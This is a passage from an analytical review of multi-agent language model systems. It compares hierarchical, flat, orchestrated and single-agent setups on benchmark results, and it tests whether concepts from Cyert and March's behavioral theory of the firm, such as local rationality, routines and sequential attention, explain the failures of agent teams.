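Accountability therefore mattered only when the final answer passed through the accountable agent, and only because it changed which model did the work. Managers hold employees accountable in the hope of making them more careful, which would be a much broader effect. Voting and debate could not have shown an effect, since labeling an agent accountable changed nothing in them.

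Chen and colleagues also could not predict which model would be better at merging answers. The better merger was also the stronger model on its own on one of the three datasets in the first run, all three in the second and one in the third. The best placement changed again when they assigned different models to the roles. On HotpotQA, GLM-5.2 alone scored 0.53 and DeepSeek-V4 alone scored 0.50, both higher than either version of the Blender team. Across five benchmarks, no procedure clearly beat the best single model, and the largest lead was 0.54 to 0.53.

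Chen and colleagues also compared three complete organizations, one of them modeled on the ministries of Tang-dynasty China. Under the same procedure, the organizations' math scores differed by up to 20 points, and the researchers conclude that organization independently affects the results. But identical teams differed by 17 points by chance, so the accountability result is better evidence. That result also comes from very few questions, and the researchers say their findings show the direction of an effect and a mechanism for it, without claiming statistical significance.

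### Agents organized like a company

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, compared organizations on a larger scale, testing a hierarchy, a flat organization and a single agent on three models. The hierarchy has three layers. In the first, executive agents plan the work and decide how much checking it needs. In the second, a drafter and a reviewer produce an answer, with a specialist if necessary. The third puts the answer into the required form. In the flat organization, nearly the same agents discuss the task as equals.

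| Benchmark | Model | Single agent | Flat group | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (word overlap) | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| MuSR (accuracy) | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (word overlap) | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 |
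| | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 |

The hierarchy beat the single agent in all nine comparisons and the flat group in seven. It used 46 to 79% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than the flat group, so more computing can't explain its lead over that group. With GPT-5 mini on MuSiQue, the hierarchy scored almost 18 points higher than the single agent using about four times as many tokens, while the flat group scored slightly lower than the single agent using about ten times as many. This is some of the best evidence that adding agents does little good without a suitable structure. The hierarchy's lead over the single agent is harder to interpret, since the hierarchy used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens.

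The scoring may explain part of the hierarchy's success. On MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0, a correct answer inside a long sentence gets a low score because most of the sentence's words are not in the reference answer. The hierarchy gives the last step to an agent that fits the answer to the benchmark's requirements, while in the flat group this agent is one of several participants. On MuSR, the only one of the three benchmarks scored by accuracy, the hierarchy beat the flat group by about 2 points with one model and lost with the other two. If most of the benefit comes from formatting, a single agent followed by a formatting step might get much of it with less computation.

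*Team of Rivals*, the system that Vijayaraghavan and colleagues built at Isotopes AI, gives checking a larger role. It has more than 50 agents, divided into planners, executors and critics. The planners set the acceptance criteria before the work starts, and a critic can reject the result outright, which sends it back to the same team. The agent that wrote the code can't approve it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compare the critics to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from the psychologist James Reason. Each layer of checks misses some errors, but an error gets through only if every layer misses it.

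They report results from 522 sessions with real users, in which the system caught more than 90% of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6%. This is a company's account of its own product, and the percentage depends on how completely the missed errors were counted. It also measures only how much the critics caught, not how this structure compares with another. The system uses models from several providers so that they will not share weaknesses. A critic may therefore catch an error because it has the authority to reject work, or because it runs on a different model from the agent that made the error.

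### Organizational principles for machines

The mixed results may be partly due to copying structures made for people. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, argue that developers should draw on organization science but adapt it to how language models behave. A firm gives its employees incentives through contracts and rewards, while developers set an agent's incentives by specifying its reward function. Agents also have trouble keeping to a role over a long conversation, a problem standard theories of organization design do not cover.

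Xian and colleagues give a test for whether a principle is useful. Let S be the system, H the principle and H₀ the principle it would replace, and let R measure performance. Averaged over a set of tasks, the new principle is constructive if

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

Under this definition, a principle's value depends on the system and the tasks. A rule that helps one model may therefore fail with another, as Chen and colleagues found with accountability.

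Their main design principle is to balance the agents' abilities so that the system behaves consistently each time it makes the same kind of decision. They illustrate the choices with an agent that needs many software tools. If one agent handles all the tools, it needs a very capable model to understand and compare them, and it is more likely to invent tools that do not exist. Alternatively, each software provider can supply an agent that knows its own tools, so the user's agent only has to explain what it needs. A third option is to assign planning, retrieval and checking to separate agents. The second and third designs demand less of the user's agent but create more places where coordination can fail.

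Xian and colleagues make a similar comparison for medical systems. Giving each agent a medical specialty and combining their opinions makes it easier to choose the right experts for a case, while giving each agent one step of a fixed procedure makes errors easier to trace. As a system grows, they expect gains from specialization to compete with the increasing work of communication and management, as in firms. They draw these proposals from existing research and call them preliminary.

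### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

Suppose the coder in the candle shop misreads a tax rule because its model is weak, and a new tester catches the mistake. Adding the tester fixes the problem, but the lack of a tester did not cause the misreading. The same may be true of the ChatDev repairs. They suggest that structure affects how often the group succeeds, but they do not show what caused the original failures.

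Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarize an experiment in which Huang and colleagues put mistakes into individual agents' messages and measured how much the group's performance fell. It fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. The cause in each case was mistakes in individual agents' messages, but the structure determined how much damage followed.

Reading traces more closely may not settle what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents 289 traces from 121 system configurations, in which several experts were asked to mark the steps that led to failure. It treats some of the experts' disagreement as reasonable, because people can have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task.

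Another approach is to change a suspected step and run the task again. Ma and colleagues did this in *DoVer* (2026) by editing messages or plans in failed runs. They turned 18 to 28% of the failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30 to 60% of their hypotheses about what had gone wrong. This is better evidence than a label, but even a successful edit does not show whether the model or the organization caused the failure. If a corrected assignment makes the run succeed, the original may have been bad because the orchestrator's model was weak or because the design never gave it a fact it needed.

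The low success rate after the ChatDev repairs is just as ambiguous. The better of the two versions still failed on 19 of 32 tasks. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that such systems need deeper structural changes, but one would also expect this result if the model were too weak for those tasks.

Separating the explanations requires varying both the model and the structure, as Wang and colleagues did. In their results, neither the model nor the structure was always more important. The small Llama model in a hierarchy did worse than GPT-5 mini alone on MuSiQue (32.6 against 51.3), but better on MuSR (34.0 against 29.0) and SQuAD 2.0 (44.8 against 31.3). The hierarchy's lead over the flat group grew on SQuAD 2.0 from about 17 points with Llama to 35 with GPT-5 mini, and on MuSiQue it was 18 or 19 points with both. The lead should have shrunk if better models made structure unimportant,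 so these results fit the conjecture, although formatting may account for some of the lead, and all three models are well behind the strongest ones of October 2026.

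## The view that weak models cause them and fewer agents do better

The main alternative to the organizational view holds that many failures in groups of agents are mistakes by individual models, such as misread instructions or malformed output, and will become rarer as models improve. It also holds that a strong single agent often does the job as well as a group, without an organization that could fail. Both claims conflict with Cemri and colleagues' conjecture that better models alone will not be enough.

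People often make these two claims together, but each needs different evidence. If weak models cause the failures, a group should improve when it gets a better model. If fewer agents do better, a single agent should match or beat a group that uses the same model and the same amount of compute. A single agent's success can count against the first claim, because a model that can do a task alone is not too weak for it.

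### Format errors and other lapses

Some failures are caused by a simple formatting error. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MASLab*, rebuilt more than 20 published methods in one software package so that differences in setup would not distort comparisons. One of these methods, AgentVerse, starts by having a model recruit a team for the question, which it must do by listing a set number of agents in a fixed format. If the model gets the format wrong, the run can end without an answer.

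When AgentVerse ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, format errors made up 57.4% of its failures on MATH (competition problems) and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge). In the remaining failures, the group gave a wrong answer. On GPQA (difficult science questions), the published share of format errors is 22.3%, but the shares for that benchmark add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly off.

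On MMLU-Pro, AgentVerse fell far behind the other methods with the two smallest Qwen models, but not with the two larger ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that groups that depend on exact formats or structured messages help only when the model has a minimum level of competence. The result is good evidence that weak models cause such failures, since the problem went away with a larger model and the same design. The design still contributed, because a less strict program might have accepted the same list of agents. Huang and colleagues recommend both better models and looser format rules.

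Other lapses persist with stronger models. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, a group of agents called OWL-Roleplaying failed 66% of the tasks with GPT-4.1. Tool-use errors accounted for 45.0% of these failures and wrong final answers for 36.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to unstable or slow tools, which a better model or better organization would not fix.

Whether a group did better than a single call also depended on the model. Leaving out simple voting, nine multi-agent methods in the package have average scores over the same ten benchmarks. Six of them beat a single call to Llama-3.3-70B, but only three beat a single call to Qwen-2.5-72B, the better model on its own. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Huang and colleagues offer another explanation, that Llama may be better at collaborating.

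### Gains that shrink as models improve

*Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* tests the second claim by repeating older comparisons with a newer model. The ChatGPT results in the table come from the papers that introduced each group, and the Gemini 2.0 Flash results come from the study's own runs of the same setups. The last column, calculated from the success rates, gives the share of the single agent's errors that the group removed.

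| Group and benchmark | Model | Single agent | Group | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT on HumanEval (code) | ChatGPT | 67.0% | 87.7% | 63% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.2% | 93.2% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration on MBPP (code) | ChatGPT | 52.2% | 68.2% | 33% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% | 80.8% | 6% |
| Debate on GSM8K (school math) | ChatGPT | 77% | 85% | 35% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.8% | 94.6% | 13% |

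Part of the decline in the groups' lead is unavoidable, because a group can gain at most 6 points over an agent that already solves 94% of the problems. But the groups also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, so this limit does not explain all of the decline.

A second comparison in the same study supports the claim less well. When the researchers moved from Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.0 Flash, both the group and the single agent solved more tasks, but the share that only the group solved and the share that only the single agent solved hardly changed. The group's lead is the difference between these two shares, so it must have stayed about the same.

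In roughly 80% of cases, the group and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed. The study attributes this to a "critical agent" that handles the hardest part of the task. If the candle shop's checkout coder cannot apply the payment company's rules correctly, adding a second storefront coder will not help. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed strong and weak models in groups with an orchestrator. In all three model families, the group did better when the strong model was the worker than when it was the orchestrator. The differences were 2 to 5 percentage points, so they could be due to chance.

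Groups are also expensive to run. On AIME, a difficult math competition, the group read 220 times as many tokens as the single agent and wrote 11 times as many. But it consistently solved more problems, so it kept its advantage on the hardest tasks.

Some of the groups' losses are a reason to use fewer agents, but they came from how the agents passed on information. In one math debate, a solver found the correct answer, but the summarizer told the solvers in the next round only that they had disagreed. The solver that had been right then proposed a different answer. A single agent would still have had the correct solution in its history.

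### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison and expanded it in a 2026 revision. It covers the single agent and the four group arrangements described earlier: independent agents, an orchestrator with workers, equal agents in discussion, and a hybrid. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and eight on two others, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. Most groups had three agents, plus an orchestrator where the design called for one.

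The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate. On financial analysis, for example, an orchestrator raised the rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Equals, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
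| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Equals, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Over all benchmarks and arrangements, the average change was −0.3%, so the groups' gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

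The traces show why the tasks differed so much. A question about a merger divides naturally among agents. One reads the news, another reads the company's official filings, and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these searches in turn and tends to stop before covering everything. But in PlanCraft, making a wall takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone on the grid, and craft the wall. The group gave one agent the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent's job was necessary.

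Results on PlanCraft support the advice to use fewer agents, but weak models explain only part of the failures. The same models failed 43.2% of the time alone and 83.0% of the time in independent groups, so splitting the work or the budget accounts for nearly half of the groups' failures.

### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a group helps. They fitted a regression, an equation that estimates the success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success on the task, and several measures of coordination. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is

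effect = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below this level, the equation predicts that more agents will help. Above it, the returns are negative, because coordination costs more than the group can still gain.

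Individual models on SWE-bench Verified show the pattern. GPT-5-nano repaired 5% of the faults alone and 35% in a group with an orchestrator, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 75% to 70%. Across this benchmark and Terminal-Bench, the 45% rule matched 94% of the 16 cases. But each success rate comes from only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A single agent that scores low through bad luck is more likely to fall below the line and is easier for a group to beat, and good luck has the opposite effect, so some of the pattern would appear by chance.

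The exact figure for the ceiling is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which leaves a wide range of possible thresholds. The 0.236 is statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 results are independent. But results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, and correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

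Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the term for the single agent's success remains significant after the correction. That term shows only that tasks easier for one agent are also easier for a group. Another term that remains significant gives better support, because it links high "error amplification" (a measure explained below) to worse results where the single agent already does well. Workbench is a clear exception to the rule, since a group of equals improved on a single agent that was already well above 45%.

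The revised study adds three newer models, tested on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best group. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model that did best alone gained least, which fits the ceiling. Since all three have the same score on the general index of ability that Kim and colleagues use, the benefit of a group seems to depend more on how well a model handles the particular task alone than on its general ability. The results therefore do not fit the view that groups stop helping once models are advanced enough.

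### Error amplification and the growth in turns

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, groups of equals 7.8 times, the hybrid 5.1 times, and groups with an orchestrator 4.4 times. The 17.2 cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks.

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. At the level of the task, it is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

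A = (1 − P_group) / (1 − P_single)

The reported average success rates are 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for single agents, so the ratio of their failure rates is 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from the second definition, which uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause.

The second measure is hard to interpret. Independent agents exchange no messages, have no coordination failures in the study's own count of error types, and take only 58% more turns than a single agent, so it is unclear how coordination failures could multiply their work 17 times. In the regression, this kind of error amplification had no detectable effect of its own on success (p = 0.658). The ranking of the arrangements is more believable than the size of the numbers, because an orchestrator can catch some errors that would pass through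 a step that only joins the agents' outputs.

The cost of coordination is easier to see in the number of turns, each of which is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula for a group of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For three agents, 3.5^1.724 is about 8.7, which gives 24 turns. For six agents, 6.5^1.724 is about 25.2, which gives 69. Doubling the group nearly triples the turns. If the budget stays at 4,800 tokens, six agents have about 70 tokens for each turn, enough for a few sentences. A single agent, which took 7.2 turns on average, has about 670 tokens per turn.

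The result for six agents is an extrapolation, because the main experiments used at most four. The arrangement of the agents also matters a great deal, since groups of three took 11.4 turns when the agents worked independently and 26.1 when they worked as equals. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but in their separate test with up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

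### What the equation and the budget leave out

The regression predicts only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little predictive power.

The equation does better at ranking the arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the three newer models, however, it always picked the hybrid, when either a group with an orchestrator or a group of equals always did better.

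The study's fixed token budget is a more basic limit. Three agents that share one budget each get about a third of it, and they each have to use some of that to read the task and write messages. Kim and colleagues partly attribute the poor results on PlanCraft to this, because the agents used most of their tokens on their own reasoning before they could communicate. People often use a group because they want to put more computation into a task. The study gave every setup the same amount, so some groups that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget.

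The budgets may not have been fully equal either. Groups with an orchestrator succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%), but had only 21.5 successes per 1,000 tokens, compared with 67.7. These ratios would be nearly the same if both had used the same number of tokens, so the 4,800 tokens probably exclude some of the groups' communication. If so, the groups used more computing than the single agents, which makes their losses look worse and may explain part of their gains on financial analysis.

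### Other comparisons at equal cost

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, summarize earlier work as showing that simpler methods generally do better on the same budget. They report that best-of-N sampling, which asks the same model for several answers and keeps the best one, often matches or beats multi-agent designs under this condition. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that single agents with the same tools and retrieved documents often match groups at much lower cost. These summaries don't include the size of the differences or the tasks on which they appeared.

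A comparison between a team and a single agent can be unfair even when both use the same amount of computing. The same paper describes a proof by Ao and colleagues (2026) that researchers cannot separate the effect of organization from the effect of information when both change at once. If the candle shop's team can search the payment company's website and the single agent cannot, the team's success may have nothing to do with how it divides the work. The paper's own experiment keeps the model, tools and prompts the same across arrangements but lets the total computing vary, so it doesn't show which arrangement is best for a given amount of computing.

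Ishfaq and Melo take the success of simpler methods as a sign that poor coordination, rather than weak models, causes the failures. This is reasonable when a group of agents fails at a task the same model can do alone. It does not apply to the many tasks on which the group and the single model both fail, where the model may well be too weak.

### When a group is worth its cost

One reason to split a task among several agents is that it is too large for one agent's context window. This reason weakens as context windows grow, and *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* names longer contexts as one reason groups of agents are losing their advantage over single agents.

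Speed is a more lasting benefit, provided that the parts of the task don't depend on each other. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster several processors can finish a job than one. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on s processors, the largest possible speedup is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

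Five agents can therefore be up to 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work is parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% is. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested this prediction on sets of 20 coding jobs, using teams of up to five agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. Teams gained the most on parallel work, but on average they stayed below the predicted limit. On mostly sequential work, teams with assigned jobs used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

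The same experiment shows that structure can matter even when the model stays the same. The experimenters assigned jobs in advance in some teams, while agents in the others discussed and chose their own. The median number of failed tests during a run was 4 with assigned jobs and 19 without, partly because agents overwrote each other's files. The median speedup was 1.36 with assigned jobs and 0.88 without, so the typical self-organizing team was slower than a single agent. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not equalize the teams' budgets, and the good assignments came from people who knew which jobs depended on which, something an orchestrator would have to work out for itself.

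Checking has a similar effect. Kim and colleagues found that groups in which an orchestrator or other agents check the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis. Independent agents, which have no checks, made 4.6% more. Agents with an orchestrator forgot earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2% for single agents. Since the models were the same, the way the agents were arranged must have changed the error rate. But groups with an orchestrator took almost four times as many turns as single agents and did not succeed more often overall, so the checks were worth the extra turns only on some tasks.

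## What the behavioral theory of the firm predicts, and the case against applying it to language models

Cyert and March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company can work against itself even when its members are capable and each acts sensibly. If the same is true of groups of language model agents, some failures will remain even with better structures, the remedy under the organizational view, and better models, the remedy under the weak-model view.

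Cyert and March wrote about people, who have wages, careers and long memories. To explain anything about agents, their theory must yield predictions that a trace could contradict. It must also withstand the objection that a group of agents lacks most of the defining features of a firm.

### How reasonable people make an inconsistent firm

Economists in the 1950s usually described a firm as a single decision maker that compares all its options and picks the most profitable one. Cyert, March and their colleague Herbert Simon thought this left out how people decide. Augier (2009) explains in *Cyert March and the Carnegie School* that they wanted to account for limited attention, mistakes, and decision makers who pursue several goals that may have no common measure.

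March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) starts from bounded rationality. People try to act rationally, but they can't examine every option or foresee every consequence, so they settle for an option that is good enough. An organization copes with the same limits by splitting a problem until each part is small enough for one department. Management might ask the purchasing department to keep prices down and the production department to keep the machines running. After a while, the people in purchasing treat low prices as the goal, because nearly everything they read and discuss concerns prices. They buy cheaper steel, which meets their target, and the machines jam. Cyert and March use the term *local rationality* for this pattern, in which each department solves its part of the problem by its own goal and nobody optimizes the whole.

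March added a political side to the theory in "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" (1962), which describes the firm as a coalition of members with different interests who stay together through bargains. Shareholders want dividends, workers want higher wages, and the sales staff want large stocks of every product. The 1963 book states the consequence: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." Gibbons's *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019) treats this line as one of the theory's foundations.

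March thought executives could not unite a firm behind a single aim just by paying members for their consent, because members also bargain for authority, good treatment and promises about policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over most of the professors by promising to favor strategy over finance. The promise keeps the majority's support, but it also becomes one of the school's goals. A firm makes such promises over the years in separate bargains with different people, so the promises may well contradict each other.

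Bargaining also affects what members tell each other. Cyert and March expected departments to slant their reports to influence decisions, and readers to allow for this. A sales department may forecast too many orders to make sure it never runs out of stock, while the factory has learned to plan for fewer.

Firms live with these conflicts through what Cyert and March call *quasi-resolution of conflict*, keeping incompatible goals from colliding without reconciling them. Splitting the firm into departments helps because each department deals mainly with its own goal. Modest targets also help, because a firm that only has to meet one goal well enough has room to pursue others. The firm can also use *sequential attention*, dealing with conflicting goals one after another. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, describe a firm under pressure both to keep production steady and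 to satisfy its customers. The firm can attend to production first and customers later, without ever deciding how much of one to give up for the other. As a result, its goals are inconsistent over time.

The last mechanism is the *routine*, a recurring procedure that an organization learned from experience and applies by rule. Each step in a routine triggers the next, and the people who carry it out often can't say why it works. Routines save the firm from solving the same problem repeatedly. But Cyert and March held that a firm looks for a new solution mainly when it misses a target, and that it starts searching close to the old one. A firm can therefore keep following a routine after the conditions that made it useful have changed.

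### A firm that attends to the target it last missed

Suppose a factory has two monthly targets, to spend at most €100,000 and to have no more than five minor accidents. Each hour of safety inspections costs €200, and every 20 hours prevent one accident. With 90 hours of inspections, the factory spends €108,000 in total and has three accidents.

Each month, the factory attends to the target it missed the month before and follows a routine for that target. It cuts inspections to 30 hours if it overspent and restores them to 90 if it had too many accidents.

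| Month | Target that gets attention | Inspection hours | Spending | Accidents | Target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 90 | €108,000 | 3 | Cost |
| 1 | Cost | 30 | €96,000 | 6 | Safety |
| 2 | Safety | 90 | €108,000 | 3 | Cost |
| 3 | Cost | 30 | €96,000 | 6 | Safety |

Each decision is a sensible response to the previous month, but the factory never meets both targets at once. It could do so with 50 hours of inspections, which would mean spending exactly €100,000 and having five accidents. The managers can miss this solution even if they are unselfish and remember both targets, because they respond to one target at a time and neither routine sets inspections at 50 hours.

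Over the three months, the factory averages €100,000 in spending and five accidents a month, so a quarterly report would show that it met both targets. The swings appear only in the monthly record, just as many failures in a group of agents appear only in the trace.

The cycle comes from combining sequential attention with routines that overshoot. If the factory changed inspections by 20 hours at a time, it would go from 90 hours to 70, still overspend, go to 50, and then stop because it had met both targets. A developer who saw a group of agents swing between two goals could therefore try smaller corrections before redesigning the whole group.

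Morecroft (1983), in *Rationality and Structure in Behavioral Models of Business Systems*, recommends analyzing simulated companies in much the same way. He assumes that each decision maker intends to act rationally. He then looks for the limits on what that person can take into account and uses simulations to show how such decisions can produce counterintuitive behavior in the company as a whole.

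### Evidence from human organizations

The best-known study of local rationality is a small one by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon (1958). They had 23 executives from one manufacturing company read a long case about a steel company and write down its most important problem. Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17. Four of the five production executives said the company needed to clarify its organization, compared with four of the other 18. All of them had read the same text, so the differences must have come from the executives themselves.

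If department made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of at least five of the six sales executives naming sales. That is decent evidence for such a small group, but it doesn't show that working in sales changed how these people saw problems, because people who already cared about sales may have chosen to work there. James Walsh (1988) studied the same question with 121 managers and found much weaker support for the idea that people see mainly their own department's problems.

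Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988) studied how the top managers of eight microcomputer companies made strategic decisions. Politics was common where the chief executive was autocratic, and it was associated with poor company performance. The managers formed stable coalitions with people who were similar in age or had offices nearby, rather than new alliances for each issue. Eight companies are too few to show whether politics caused poor performance or poor performance caused politics. The stable alliances suggest that coalitions may depend less on what members want from a particular decision than a simple bargaining model would imply.

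Henrich Greve (2008) tested sequential attention on insurance companies in Norway. He used each company's past and similar companies to estimate the size and performance it aimed for. Companies that were smaller than they aimed to be tended to grow faster, especially when their performance was already satisfactory. They seem to have attended to size once they no longer had to worry about performance. This is a fixed order of priority, unlike the factory's rule of attending to whatever went wrong last. Greve had to infer attention from growth because he could not observe what managers discussed. In *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals*, Hu (2012) notes that earlier empirical work had covered at most two goals, so little was known about how even human firms handle more.

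Routines are easier to study in a laboratory. Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game whose goal was to move a particular card to a target position. One player could exchange a card with the target only if the colors matched, and the other only if the numbers matched. Over many hands, the pairs became faster and their moves more regular, as if each player's move triggered the other's. They sometimes used a familiar sequence when a shorter one would have worked. Massimo Egidi and Alessandro Narduzzo (1997) used the same game to show where such habits come from. They trained some pairs on hands that favored one strategy and others on hands that favored another. When all the pairs later played the same hands, many kept using the strategy they had learned, even when the other was better.

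This last experiment is the best model for research on agents because the experimenters controlled what the players had learned. If they had watched only the later hands, they could not have distinguished a learned routine from a natural preference for one strategy.

### Three predictions that a trace could refute

A useful prediction has to rule something out, but Cyert and March's concepts are so broad that people can find them in almost any trace after the fact. For example, they can attribute an argument between agents to conflicting interests and an agreement to a bargain.

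| Mechanism | What the trace should show | What would count against it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Agents keep preferences tied to their roles even when these harm the whole task, and they trade concessions or form alliances | Agents drop these preferences when they learn what the whole task needs, and they never trade | Imitation of the prompt |
| Routine | A procedure that worked before returns in a case it does not fit | Agents adapt to the new case, or use the procedure before they could have learned it | Repetition in text generation |
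| Sequential attention | After missing one target, the group works more on it and less on the other, and reverses this after missing the other | Work on both targets increases, or the shifts do not follow the misses | Lost context |

Suppose the candle shop's tester keeps rejecting the finished shop over a slightly crooked logo while the customer's deadline passes. This may reflect a preference tied to the tester's role, or, if the prompt describes a strict tester, the model may simply be producing text that fits the description. Researchers can separate the two explanations by varying the role and the information independently. They could give one agent the title of tester along with everything the group knows, and another only the test results and no title. The agent with the title should be stricter if the strictness comes from imitation, and the agent with restricted information should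 be stricter if it comes from local rationality.

Bargaining is a harder test than strictness because it requires an agent to give something up. For example, the storefront coder might accept a 30-minute reservation if the checkout coder agrees to write the shared tax calculation. Two agents that just repeat their positions until the manager decides are not bargaining, however long they continue. Similarly, *MiniCorp* (2026), which studies agents running a company that sells products online, notes that its total of 15,970 messages doesn't show whether any of them changed what the company did.

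Under the same study's criteria, a behavior counts as the organization's own only if it isn't a "model default", because a model trained as an assistant brings habits with it. Instructions can also produce something that looks like company policy. In one run, a company whose agents received guidance spent about $1,700 on advertising over 26 weeks. In another, a company whose agents received none spent about $50. Someone who saw only the accounts might conclude that the first company had developed a strategy of investing in growth. The guided company also did much better, with $1,913 left after advertising compared with a loss of $7, but that doesn't show that the agents came up with the strategy themselves.

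The concept of a routine is difficult to apply to language models because they tend to repeat themselves. A step that already appears several times in the history can become more likely to appear again, so an agent can get stuck in a loop without having learned anything. A routine differs from such a loop because it comes from earlier experience and a particular situation triggers it.

The candle shop's agents might first work on a project with an unreliable server, learn to restart it after every failed test, and save this advice in their notes. If they still restart the server after every failed test in the next project, where it is reliable, they have carried over a routine that no longer fits. Deleting the note should end the habit. If it doesn't, or if agents that never worked with the unreliable server behave the same way, the habit probably comes from the model.

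This kind of comparison has a precedent in research on human firms. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* simulates two competing firms that differ only in how they make decisions in one routine, and compares the effects on organizational behavior and profits. Researchers can make the same comparison between two groups of agents that differ in a single stored procedure.

It is easy to mistake other shifts in work for sequential attention, because when a group has a fixed budget, extra work on one target leaves less for the other, whatever the reason for the change. The prediction therefore depends on timing. Work should move toward a target after the group misses it, and back after the group misses the other.

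Even the right timing could have a simpler cause. If the software has cut the stock requirement from the manager's history, the manager will respond only to complaints about speed. Repeating both targets in every prompt would test this. If the manager can restate both and the work still swings between them, lost context doesn't fully explain the swings. The order in which messages arrive could also be the cause. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, observe that agents often run strictly one after another. An orchestrator that receives one report at a time may deal with one problem at a time for that reason alone, so researchers should also try giving it both reports together.

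All three tests need a single agent for comparison. If one agent with both targets swings between them as much as a group does, the behavior may reflect the model's attention and doesn't need an organizational explanation.

### The case against the comparison

Xian and colleagues want developers to borrow from organization science, but they also list how the two kinds of system differ. The table follows their comparison. Each row except the one on actors gives what determines the characteristic.

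| Characteristic | For-profit organization | System of language model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Strategy, size, environment, interactions | Function or task, engineering constraints |
| Actors | People with bounded rationality | Language model agents |
| Goals | Management | The user or provider |
| Incentives | Contracts, visibility of tasks, balance of risk and reward | A reward function, specified in design or deployment |
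| Oversight | Directors or trustees | The creators of the platform, following regulations |
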